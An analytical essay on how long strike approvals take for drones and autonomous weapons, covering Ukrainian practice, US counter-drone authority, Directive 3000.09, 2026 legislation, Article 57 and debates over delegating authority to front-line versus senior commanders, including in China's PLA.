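The usual figures for decision time in Ukraine are five minutes at the tactical level and 30 minutes at the operational level, where headquarters coordinate larger formations. They come from the trade publication Army Technology, which attributes them to one unnamed observer of the war. The observer calls them a common standard for Ukrainian and Russian forces.

This is thin evidence. The observer does not say when a "decision cycle" starts or ends, so it could include spotting the target or only deciding about it. The observer also does not sound neutral about speed, predicting that eventually "everything will be in milliseconds" and asking whether the West can risk keeping a person in the loop if Russia or China does not. The figure for Russia comes from the same observer, who may have seen one side much better than the other.

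Five minutes is still plausible for a small Ukrainian strike team of the kind CSIS describes, because the commander who decides on the strike works alongside the pilot, so the team has little need of a distant headquarters for each target.

For these crews, reaching the target may take longer than deciding to strike it. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that 10–20% of drones reach their target without AI-assisted navigation and 70–80% do with it, although the strikes are still not very precise. A crew that sends one drone at a time needs an average of six to seven launches to reach the target at a 15% success rate, and one to two at 75%. If each attempt takes 20 minutes, AI-assisted navigation cuts the average time to reach the target from over two hours to under half an hour, while an instant decision would save five minutes. AI speeds up the slowest step here, and a short approval chain lets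 the crew keep most of the benefit.

### Who may shoot down a drone over a base?

Drones over military bases are the clearest test of how much delay missing authority causes, because the other causes are mostly absent. The target comes to the defenders, their weapon may already be in place, and the attacker determines how long they have to respond. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour arrives two minutes after a radar detects it 5 kilometres away. Three headquarters cannot review a request to fire in that time, so the drone will get through unless the people on duty already have the authority to fire.

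Troops in combat usually have that authority. Steckler notes that crews acting in self-defence can return fire without going through the standard targeting process. However, nobody has settled whether an autonomous system can act in self-defence.

Commanders inside the United States have had much less freedom. In December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia for 17 days, and nobody shot them down. Federal law (10 U.S.C. 130i) allowed the defense secretary to authorise personnel to disable or destroy drones that threatened certain kinds of facility, such as nuclear and missile-defence sites. Elsewhere, commanders had to rely on the general right of self-defence, and it was doubtful whether that right allowed them to shoot down a drone that was only filming a runway. They also had to consider passing airliners and where the wreckage would land. More authority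 would have removed the legal doubt, but somebody would still have had to weigh those risks.

Guidance that the Pentagon announced in January 2026 loosened the limits. Installation commanders could now treat unauthorised surveillance as a threat and no longer had to wait until a drone crossed the fence line. This changed who could act and when, so it could shorten decision latency directly. If a drone is first seen 5 kilometres out, acting at once rather than at the fence saves most of the two minutes.

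Many other recent orders with "drone" in the title are about purchasing. The 2025 executive order *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* called for faster procurement, and the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme is a competition for more than $1 billion in contracts. The new four-star command for autonomous warfare is also partly a response to slow acquisition.

The corrected counter-drone memorandum of November 2026 covers both the purchase and use of the weapons. Officials who have to record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" may approve requests more often and sooner. But a base that has to request approval must still wait for someone else to decide, and if it has only two minutes to act, the approval will probably come too late.

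### Delays before the first request

Waiting for permission to fire is only one of eight barriers that Steckler finds to widespread US military use of autonomous drones. The others are unsolved technical problems, resistance to change, bureaucratic processes, politics, a lack of manufacturing capacity, testing, and difficulty fitting new systems into existing units. The categories overlap, and Steckler does not measure how much delay each one causes. But the examples involve delays of months and years, while the approval times above run from minutes to days.

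Testing can take the longest. The Navy awarded a contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012, after an urgent request from the field. The aircraft flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, and decided to give it up in 2024. Ukraine has cut testing and approval of unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. It can do this because the drones are cheap and a unit can throw away the ones that fail. Faults would be harder to accept in an autonomous weapon that chooses its own targets, and Steckler wants the Pentagon to keep testing but modernise it.

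Purchasing also causes delays. The Pentagon launched the Replicator programme in 2023 to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucratic hurdles. Because the money came through the armed services, the services required the team to use their existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. By contrast, LUCAS, a cheap attack drone built by a very small company, went from contract to combat in less than a year.

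Before a program can run on a government network, officials must also judge it secure enough and grant it an "authorization to operate". CSET's *Outpaced* calls this process a major barrier to getting secure systems to troops quickly, despite decades of attempts to reform it. A unit waiting for authorisation doesn't have the AI, so the length of its approval chain for strikes makes no difference yet.

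Ordinary staff work still takes time after a system arrives. Before flying a medium-sized drone like the Shadow, an Army crew needs an approved flight schedule, a risk assessment, a mission brief, maintenance inspections and preflight checks. Units shorten several of these steps in combat and skip many of them for small, expendable drones. Someone also has to assign radio frequencies and keep the drone away from helicopters and artillery shells. Those jobs get harder as the number of drones grows, so a force that buys thousands of them may create more coordination work than its software removes.

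Higher up, much of the paperwork still takes as long as it used to. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) sees little sign of a revolution in automating office work at the Pentagon, and describes the position of the action officers who prepare papers and take them through the building. Their work rarely delays a single strike, but it can delay the policy on who may approve one, and a division waiting for new rules has to keep using the old ones.

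Steckler expects a war with a major power to remove many of these barriers, because leaders would fund more research, shorten reviews and tolerate more failure. Factories and supply chains would take longer to change. Human approval would probably remain, since Steckler finds it hard to imagine military leaders giving up their authority over the use of force in the near future. If that is right, the wait for permission will make up a larger share of the total time as the other delays shrink, just as it did in the launcher calculation.

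A commander's lack of trust in a system can cause delay. During the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in Yemen in 2024, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because the captain was unsure about using the system in combat, according to a defence official whom Steckler interviewed. The decision was already the captain's to make, so delegating it further would not have helped.

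## What must a human decide under law and policy, and at what rank?

The law causes little of the delay in getting permission to fire. US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every attack, and the main treaty rule on precautions applies to whoever decides on an attack, whatever their rank. Requests go from a platoon up to a division mostly because of rules of engagement, which senior commanders and defence ministers set and can change.

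### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither the 2012 original nor the 2023 version makes clear what level is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government defended "appropriate" as a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually.

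An officer who launches a munition with instructions to attack any missile launcher in a valley during the next hour could therefore satisfy the rule before take-off, for instance by choosing a valley with no farmhouses. The directive also requires the weapon to stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request an operator's input.

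According to the Department of Defense, some autonomous weapons need a special senior review beyond the testing and oversight that every weapon goes through. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. The vice chairman and two under secretaries must approve it again before forces receive it. Because they approve a type of weapon rather than an attack, their review might delay a new munition for months, but it does not lengthen the time that a request about one launcher spends at a brigade headquarters.

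Four categories are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, as long as they have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks by hitting objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
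- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

Cyber weapons fall outside the directive altogether, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review, though not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice can follow the waiver, so this requirement does not delay urgent waivers.

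The review may rarely have mattered in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. Breaking Defense (2023) points out that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or any that did had received a waiver. The spokesperson's statement is seven years old and doesn't show whether developers avoided some designs to escape the review. Still, it gives little reason to think this review was holding back American autonomous weapons.

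### Was the directive revised in 2026?

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year. Just Security described the update as still pending on July 24, but a new version may have replaced the 2023 requirements since then.

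In the memorandum, the White House calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which describes a human on the loop more closely than a human in the loop. An update that used this definition would not need to add an approval before each attack.

It also says the update should ensure respect for the chain of command. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses a memorandum that makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for how forces use AI. Commanders would then remain free to decide which rank approves what.

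### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on June 10, 2026. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgement into law and partly define it. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it selected targets.

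The committee would also write the existing senior review into law and set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such evidence is now scarce, so the earlier comparison of local and senior approval had to use assumed error rates. A good record of incidents would help the Pentagon measure them. Realistic testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, which makes that part of the plan less convincing.

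None of this bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each shot. The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its only absolute prohibition in this area is on using AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's account mentions no minimum rank for a decision to attack. The contents list of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) puts human oversight of force and oversight of the rules of engagement in separate sections.

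The House Armed Services Committee's version would affect more of the kill chain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the committee would extend the directive to AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including software for planning, developing targets and matching weapons to them. The directive would then cover decision-support systems such as Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but worries that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved.

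The committee's text is still a proposal. On July 14 a Senate motion to move towards debating the bill won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. The last action listed in LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) is another motion to begin debate, on July 27. In recent years Congress has usually finished its defence act in December, often by putting a compromise text into a different bill, so the provisions could still become law even if S. 4784 never gets a vote on passage.

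### Would a legal minimum cost too much speed?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to go further and guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. The group argues that without a few seconds to think, an operator only approves the machine's choice.

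It also sets out the case for speed fairly. Software can process far more data than any staff, a force that decides faster than its enemy has an advantage, and an autonomous weapon can keep working after the enemy jams its radio link. A five-second delay would make almost no difference to the first two benefits in an ordinary strike. In the launcher example, it would add 0.2% to a 43-minute attack.

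The objection is much stronger in a massed attack. If defenders have two minutes to respond to a wave of drones, as in the earlier example, one operator who spends five seconds on each drone can decide on at most 24. The proposal addresses this by exempting defensive systems, much as the directive does. It doesn't solve the problem for an attack drone that loses its link, because no operator can then make the five-second decision. A commander would have to get a waiver in advance or accept that the drone might do nothing.

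The five-second minimum is less well supported than the exemptions. The group relies on research suggesting that people understand almost nothing of a situation in under three seconds and gain little after about seven. But one of the studies it cites tested drivers in simulated automated cars, and an operator may need longer to tell a missile launcher from a lorry under trees. The paper also says that when the whole engagement takes ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second minimum. It concedes that the minimum would not guarantee good oversight. A five-second rule would probably stop a military from fielding offensive weapons that leave operators no time, but most of the benefit would depend on what the operator could see and understand in those seconds.

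### How does rank enter?

Rules of engagement reserve some decisions for senior officers, often because of the civilian harm that staff expect.

A 2009 instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the US method for estimating collateral damage, which has five levels. At the first level, staff confirm the target and look for civilian or protected buildings nearby. At the next three, they work out with increasing precision whether some choice of weapon, fuse or direction of attack would keep the danger away from those buildings. They estimate civilian deaths and injuries only at the fifth level, using the type of building and the number of people likely to be in it at that time of day.

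The rules for an operation then link the estimate to a rank. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any air strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all had been approved. Referral took time and blocked none of these strikes, but it may have led planners to redesign others so that they expected no more than 30 civilian deaths. The count would not include those redesigned strikes.

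The threshold is a policy choice. The law of war forbids excessive civilian harm but sets no numerical limit, and a strike below the threshold can still be unlawful. A government can speed up approvals by raising the level of civilian harm that a brigade commander may accept, but this exposes civilians to more strikes that no senior officer has reviewed.

### One strike request, step by step

Suppose the rules let a brigade commander approve strikes that staff expect to kill no civilians, and a division commander approve strikes that they expect to kill up to five. The request about the launcher under the trees might then go as follows.

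1. **Identification.** The platoon leader reports the vehicle's position and the reasons for thinking it is a launcher. The software's label counts as evidence, but US forces normally require positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the target is a lawful one. An analyst looks at the images and asks for another pass by the drone.
2. **Permission.** The brigade's staff check that the rules allow attacks on launchers in this area, and that the site is not on the no-strike list of places such as hospitals.
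3. **Danger area.** The brigade's ordinary shells could hurt people within 200 metres, and the farmhouse is 120 metres away.
4. **A different weapon.** A guided shell might reduce the danger area to 80 metres, which would leave the farmhouse outside it. The expected deaths would fall to zero and the brigade commander could decide at once. In this case the brigade has no guided shells left.
5. **Casualty estimate.** The staff assume that four people are in the house and expect two of them to die. The brigade commander may not accept that, so the request goes to division.
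6. **Decision.** The division commander, with a lawyer's advice, weighs the two expected deaths against the value of destroying the launcher. The commander can approve the strike, refuse it, find another unit with a better weapon, or have the drone follow the launcher until it moves away from the house.
7. **Execution.** The brigade fires and keeps watching. If children run towards the vehicle while there is still time to stop, the people controlling the attack must stop it.

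A commander could save the most time at step 4. With the earlier timings, a guided shell that made one referral unnecessary would save ten minutes, while software that did its part instantly would save only three.

Senior review does not necessarily fix a weakness in step 5. The estimate counts people near the target but assumes that the staff have identified the target correctly. If the vehicle is actually a farmer's lorry, the estimate is still two deaths, not including the farmer. A division commander who concentrates on the number may approve the strike for the same reason that the brigade requested it. The 2009 instruction also warned that the method did not account for secondary explosions, which matters a good deal if the launcher is carrying a missile.

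### Self-defence

US standing rules of engagement give unit commanders the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or a demonstrated intention to commit one. If the vehicle's crew opened fire on the platoon, the platoon leader could shoot back without asking permission or waiting for a casualty estimate from the brigade. The leader would still have to aim at the enemy and use no more force than the threat required.

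Acting in self-defence is much quicker than requesting a strike, so the definition of hostile intent matters a great deal. A narrow definition covers a crew pointing a weapon at the platoon. A broad one could also include a crew that may fire at another unit later that day, allowing a front-line leader to bypass the approval chain for many strikes that look more like ordinary targeting. Commanders can limit this by defining the threat tightly, but too tight a definition may make soldiers hesitate under fire.

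### Article 57 and the battalion commander

The main treaty rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, although US military manuals impose a similar duty to take feasible precautions.

Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". They must also warn civilians in advance where circumstances permit. If it becomes clear during the attack that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend it.

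The article does not specify a number of approvals or minutes, and one competent officer could carry out all of these duties alone. Several states, including Britain, understand "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. A staff with two minutes to act on a launcher may therefore check less than a staff planning to bomb a bridge next week. Technology can also raise the standard. If software can compare the vehicle with an hour of earlier drone footage in a few seconds, that check becomes feasible even when time is short.

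The legal duties in an attack fall on people. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon has decided upon an attack and must take the precautions at that point, for every target the weapon might choose. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it said that the duty to cancel an attack extended only to those with the authority and practical ability to do so. An operator who can stop a munition has that practical ability, but nobody does if the munition flies out of radio contact, so the officer who launches it needs better grounds for confidence beforehand.

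When Switzerland ratified the protocol in 1982, it declared that the precautions in the second paragraph of Article 57 bound only commanding officers at the level of "battalion or group" and above. It withdrew this reservation in 2005. Austria's 1982 declaration about Article 57 concerned the information available to a commander and did not mention rank.

The Swiss worry was understandable, since a lieutenant in a firefight has little time or information. But under the Swiss version, an army could have moved a decision to a platoon leader, who would have had no duty under that paragraph to verify the target. According to the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, most delegations at the drafting conference wanted the rule to cover close combat as well, where junior officers may have to make grave decisions about civilians.

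Without the reservation, the duty passes to lower ranks along with the authority. A platoon leader who may decide on strikes needs the drone images, some way to estimate the danger to the farmhouse, and enough training to judge whether the harm would be excessive. Legal advice is harder to provide at that level. Article 82 of the protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "at the appropriate level", but no army has a lawyer for every platoon. This is a good reason to delegate the clear cases and keep the hard ones at a headquarters that has a legal adviser.

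### How does British policy compare?

Article 57 also binds Britain. The Ministry of Defence's policy on AI in weapons, set out in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits beforehand. The ministry argues that requiring live supervision could needlessly restrict some systems, such as a warship's defences against very fast missiles.

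The British and US policies are more alike than their wording suggests. Neither requires a person to approve every attack, and neither sets a rank for the approver. The clearest difference is that Britain says it opposes weapons that would operate without meaningful human involvement, whereas the US directive requires senior review of unusual weapons but rules out no category. This difference would seldom matter to a force waiting to strike a launcher, because both countries leave the choice of approver to commanders and their rules of engagement.

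### Who answers for a mistake?

Commanders can lose a command or a promotion over a subordinate's error, even in a matter they delegated. Criminal liability is much narrower. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, prosecutors must show that a subordinate committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known about it, and that the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The exact test of knowledge varies between courts and treaties.

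A machine cannot commit a crime, so this doctrine does not fit a munition that attacks a tractor by mistake. The commander may still be liable for the decision to use it. A commander who knows that the munition confuses tractors with launchers and sends it into a valley full of farms is in a far worse position than one who sends it into an empty valley after good test results. The Senate committee's proposed incident repository could therefore matter in court as well as in testing, because once reports of the confusion circulate, a commander can less easily claim that nobody could have known.

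Honest mistakes usually lead to discipline rather than prosecution, even when many people die. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew and the soldiers directing it mistook it for a building held by the Taliban. The US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. It brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had meant to attack a hospital.

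Officers who approve strikes know that a bad one can end a career, but if a launcher escapes during a long review, the escape may never be traced to the reviewer. The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum is meant to correct this imbalance for one kind of weapon by requiring officials to record their delays and refusals.

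## Should authority move down to front-line leaders or stay with senior commanders?

The law mostly doesn't specify the approver's rank, so governments and commanders have to choose it on military and political grounds. Those who favor delegation think delay and lost detail do more harm than junior officers' mistakes. Others would keep authority with senior commanders because they think a few of those mistakes could do more harm than all the delays combined.

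### The case for delegation

In the Marine Corps Gazette (2021), Colonel Mark Boone, then deputy chief of staff of the US Marine headquarters for Europe and Africa, complains that colonels were making decisions that captains should make. He blames two decades of fighting insurgents. American forces controlled the air, their communications rarely failed, and drones sent back continuous video, so senior officers came to expect almost complete information before deciding. Strict efforts to avoid civilian deaths drew them further into small engagements. Boone expects a war against a strong opponent to remove most of these conditions, and concludes that battalions, companies and sometimes squads will have to approve their own strikes. A squad is smaller than a platoon, so Boone would sometimes place the decision below the platoon leader in the launcher example.

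Hill and Niemi (2017) criticize mission command in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, but they explain the case for moving authority down more clearly than most of its supporters. They start from the premise that an enemy adapts, so plans have to change during a fight. The side that makes good changes sooner has an advantage, and each report loses some detail as it passes up the chain. A headquarters must therefore either decide with less detail than the unit in contact has or wait for that detail and decide later.

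The missing detail may be small. Captain Theo Lipsky, who teaches at West Point, makes this case in Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint*, drawing on *War and Peace*. Tolstoy, who served as an artillery officer in the siege of Sevastopol, depicts generals who believe they are directing battles that really depend on countless small events none of them can see. Lipsky concludes that the leader closest to the ground can best piece those events together, and that distance lets a senior commander hold on to a false picture for longer. A novel proves little about command, but the point fits the launcher case, where the platoon leader might see washing on a line at the farmhouse when the division has only a number in a casualty estimate.

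Supporters of delegation also doubt that front-line leaders will always have a headquarters to consult. In Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap*, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, says that a command post made up of vehicles, tents and antennas survives for minutes on the front in Ukraine. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute in London adds that Western forces process data at a few central points, and that their opponents know this. Under its doctrine of system destruction warfare, China would use missiles, jamming or cyber attacks to break the connections between headquarters, sensors and weapons. Dean Cheng, a China specialist, says that soldiers may also stop trusting their radios if the enemy alters every third message.

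A unit that needs approval from above can't strike while the link is down. An approval rule that adds ten minutes in an exercise could therefore prevent an attack in a war. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* describes drones in Ukraine with onboard processors that let several aircraft coordinate routes and strike decisions without a link. If these drones had to wait for a division to approve each target, the force could not use this ability, which is the main strength of autonomous weapons.

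Frequent intervention from above may also discourage junior leaders from acting. Boone thinks it breeds resentment and dependence. Captain Esther Yoon, in a 2021 Air Force paper that the U.S. Army summarises, argues that a centralised operations centre spreads responsibility across so many staff that individuals avoid risk. By Boone's account, the German army that developed *Auftragstaktik* expected and corrected its officers' mistakes but did not tolerate inaction. If this is right, measured approval times understate how much central control hinders action, because they exclude the requests that discouraged leaders never send.

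Boone gives no figures to support these claims. A colonel's impression of which decisions captains used to make may be as selective as the airmen's count of missed targets in Afghanistan.

### The case for keeping authority high

Hill and Niemi reject the idea that faster decisions are generally better. They point out that George Custer exercised mission command at the Little Bighorn, where he and every soldier in his immediate command died. A force can also gain time by slowing its enemy. The Roman general Fabius saved Rome by refusing to fight Hannibal in a decisive battle, and American special operations teams have learned to isolate a target first, then set their own pace.

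Hill and Niemi also dispute the claim that history favours delegation. The Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple, both tight blocks of infantry, worked only because nobody inside them made independent decisions. Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus won battles by bringing massed musketeers under closer control. These soldiers stood shoulder to shoulder, so they are a poor guide to commanding a scattered platoon, but Hill and Niemi expect robot swarms to resemble the phalanx more than the platoon. They consider it very unlikely that a tactical leader could think faster than the machines and adjust a swarm in action without upsetting its coordination. On this view, automation moves meaningful control up the chain of command, the opposite of what supporters of delegation predict.

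Hill and Niemi also think that military talent is rare. Mission command assumes that a subordinate who knows the commander's intent will decide much as the commander would, and they think officers differ too much for that. Averages can hide these differences. Suppose 100 captains approve wrong strikes 10% of the time on average, like the local commander in the earlier example. If 90 of them are wrong 5% of the time and the other 10 are wrong 55% of the time, the average is still 10%, but an army that withheld authority from those 10 would halve its error rate. This is a reason to delegate to particular people instead of to a whole rank. It works only if superiors know their subordinates well enough to tell the two groups apart, and Boone says that *Auftragstaktik* relied on that knowledge.

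Senior commanders can see some relevant facts that front-line leaders cannot. A distant headquarters may pick up electronic signals and cyber activity that no soldier at the front can sense. A division might know that friendly scouts are hiding in the farmhouse, or that the launcher is one of six identical decoys. Kott sees good arguments for moving some decisions towards the front, but says that only a higher level of command can coordinate missiles and cyber attacks from places thousands of miles apart so that they converge on one target.

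Scarce weapons create a similar problem. Suppose a division has 12 long-range missiles and gives four to each of its three brigades. One day, the brigades find nine, two and one targets worth a missile. They can attack only seven of the 12 targets, and five missiles go unused. If the division had kept the missiles in a single pool, it could have attacked all 12. However, it could get much of the same benefit by moving missiles between brigades during the day while still letting each brigade choose its targets.

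The objection that delegating authority risks escalation is harder to answer. Hill and Niemi cite the naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis, when no local commander could reasonably expect to act freely because a bad decision might have led to nuclear war. They think social media now gives more tactical acts strategic consequences. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* raises the related concern that pursuing speed with AI may separate command from accountability and make escalation more likely.

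Another reason for elected governments to keep some decisions for themselves is that voters can remove a government that fights a war badly, but can't remove a lieutenant. A minister who learns at dawn that ceasefire talks will open at noon may want to halt a strike that was sensible the night before. To do that, the minister needs either a say in the approval or a reliable way to reach whoever gives it. But approving individual strikes can give ministers very little control, as when Donald Rumsfeld approved every high-casualty strike that commanders proposed in 2003. Governments can also control force through rules of engagement, although they have to write those rules before they know about any ceasefire talks.

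### Why can the same network push authority up or down?

With modern communications, a headquarters can supervise a distant unit closely, but it does not have to. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, compare two fast advances. The German 7th Panzer Division made many of its own decisions during the invasion of France in 1940, when its superiors could not control it in detail. In Iraq in 2003, the whole chain of command could watch the US 1st Marine Division from afar, but higher commanders chose to let it keep its autonomy.

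Simonetti and Tripodi fear that future leaders will centralize authority instead. A commander who can reach almost every unit may direct each move like a chess player rather than coach subordinates. They note that in Afghanistan the theatre commander often had to approve targets for operations that squads and platoons carried out. They expect AI to speed up observing, orienting and acting, while decisions move further up, to leaders who may treat the software as an oracle and bypass their staffs. This could end mission command. It could also make war more tempting, because leaders who think that machines carry the risk may be more willing to strike first.

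Other officers describe how live data draws senior commanders into subordinates' decisions. In a 2025 thesis summarised by the U.S. Army, Major Salvatore Corrado explains that senior commanders watching the data feel compelled to intervene when a subordinate's actions differ slightly from what they expected. Repeated intervention then reduces trust, and subordinates lose the habit of deciding. Captain Stephanie Albanese adds in another 2025 paper that AI gives every echelon the same information at once, which weakens an old reason for relying on the person on the spot. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, the French army has observed that some centralising digital tools can slow, paralyse or discourage subordinates' initiative.

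The same technology can also help junior leaders manage without a large headquarters. Kaushal thinks a small forward command post could use AI to plan complex operations that now need a big staff, and so avoid becoming a large, slow target. The equipment is also getting lighter. Dave Sterling, founder of the analytics firm Royce Geo, told Breaking Defense that a satellite link used to require a 160-pound antenna that took three men to carry. One person with a laptop, a battery pack and a Starlink terminal can now run image-recognition software from a pickup truck.

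*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes an imagined scene in Ukraine. An AI system tells a junior leader that a ravine probably hides an artillery staging point, the leader requests a strike, and it hits moments later. But the leader still has to request the strike, and it comes quickly because a person or system answers at once. Giving the leader AI cannot guarantee that quick answer.

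Lipsky worries that AI could centralise decisions even in an army that delegates them on paper, because every platoon leader might consult the same model. Many platoons could then make the same mistake at once, and the army would lose the variety of ideas that mission command should produce. Lipsky would mostly limit AI to simple, high-volume tasks such as forecasting fuel needs. That limit relies on a 2025 view of how often models invent things, and models have improved quickly since. The worry about shared mistakes remains, because even a rare mistake would reach every unit that used the model.

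The war in Ukraine doesn't settle whether the technology moves authority down to front-line leaders or up to senior commanders. A small drone lets a crew find and strike a target on its own, but it can also let a general follow every step from the rear. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* notes that Ukrainian and foreign observers credited mission command with the Ukrainian army's tactical superiority, especially early in the invasion, and Lipsky finds that American observers drew the same lesson. These accounts do not show how often a Ukrainian headquarters with live drone video overruled the unit it was watching.

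An article in War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon cannot have an industrial-age organisation, information-age technology and mission command all at once. The 1st Marine Division's advance suggests that the three can coexist for a time if senior commanders refrain from intervening.

### Does China trust its junior officers?

China faces the same choice, but with less trust between ranks. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party, and political commissars share command with regular officers at every level, according to Defense News' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025). For much of its history, the PLA also had no professional corps of sergeants like those in Western armies, and officers provided most tactical leadership (Small Wars Journal, 2026). An army without experienced sergeants has fewer people to delegate to.

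Since 2015, Chinese leaders have complained about the "five incapables". Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, lists them: some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand what higher authorities intend, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Mission command requires nearly all of these skills. In a 2024 thesis included in Air University's *The Human Dimension of the PLA*, Major Brandon Amico interprets the slogan as a sign of deep institutional distrust. But the slogan concerns ability, and the PLA responded partly with more realistic exercises against specialised opposing units, which suggests that its leaders thought training could fix the problem. Blasko, a retired US Army officer who studies the PLA, told a congressional commission that recent Chinese assessments have also questioned the force's loyalty to the Party, a doubt that training would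 do less to resolve.

Chinese military writers disagree about whether authority should move down. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future*, find that some PLA researchers want mission command because new technology and large amounts of data will overload senior decision-makers. The Party's preference for central political control works against them. Defense News reports that some special operations units and warships in distant waters already use a version of mission command. Kania cites a 2024 commentary in the PLA's newspaper that urged front-line commanders to use their "subjective initiative". *China’s Command Revolution* also argues that the PLA is not simply rigid and that central control can leave room for more initiative within limits.

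Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues expect China to adopt mission command unevenly and see risks for the United States whether China adopts it well or badly. According to Defense News, full adoption would be the most dangerous outcome for the United States and its allies because the PLA would decide faster and cope better with attacks on its headquarters and communications. If China adopted mission command badly, some units might exceed their authority in a crisis, while senior commanders might bypass the echelons in between to give orders directly to other units, a practice called skip-echelon command. In the full study, as quoted by Defense News, they warn of "more aggressive and self-interested behavior" if China gives lower commanders more power without improving their ability and discipline.

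This is the argument for keeping authority with senior commanders, applied to an opponent. Anyone who accepts it for Chinese captains has to explain why it would not apply to American ones. Better training may be a good answer, but then delegation is safe only for units that have received that training.

In research published by INSS, Joel Wuthnow compared four scenarios of a long war and found that decentralised command could improve the PLA's performance if the Central Military Commission, the Party body that runs the armed forces, did not interfere too much. That condition has looked harder to meet since January 2026, when the commission lost two experienced generals. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, only Xi Jinping and an anti-corruption official remained, and neither is a professionally trained officer.

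Beijing can't easily replace officers it distrusts with AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Concerns in the articles included untrustworthy systems, accidental escalation and whether communications would survive an intense war. AI has improved a great deal since then, but better models don't keep communications working.

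### Flexive command

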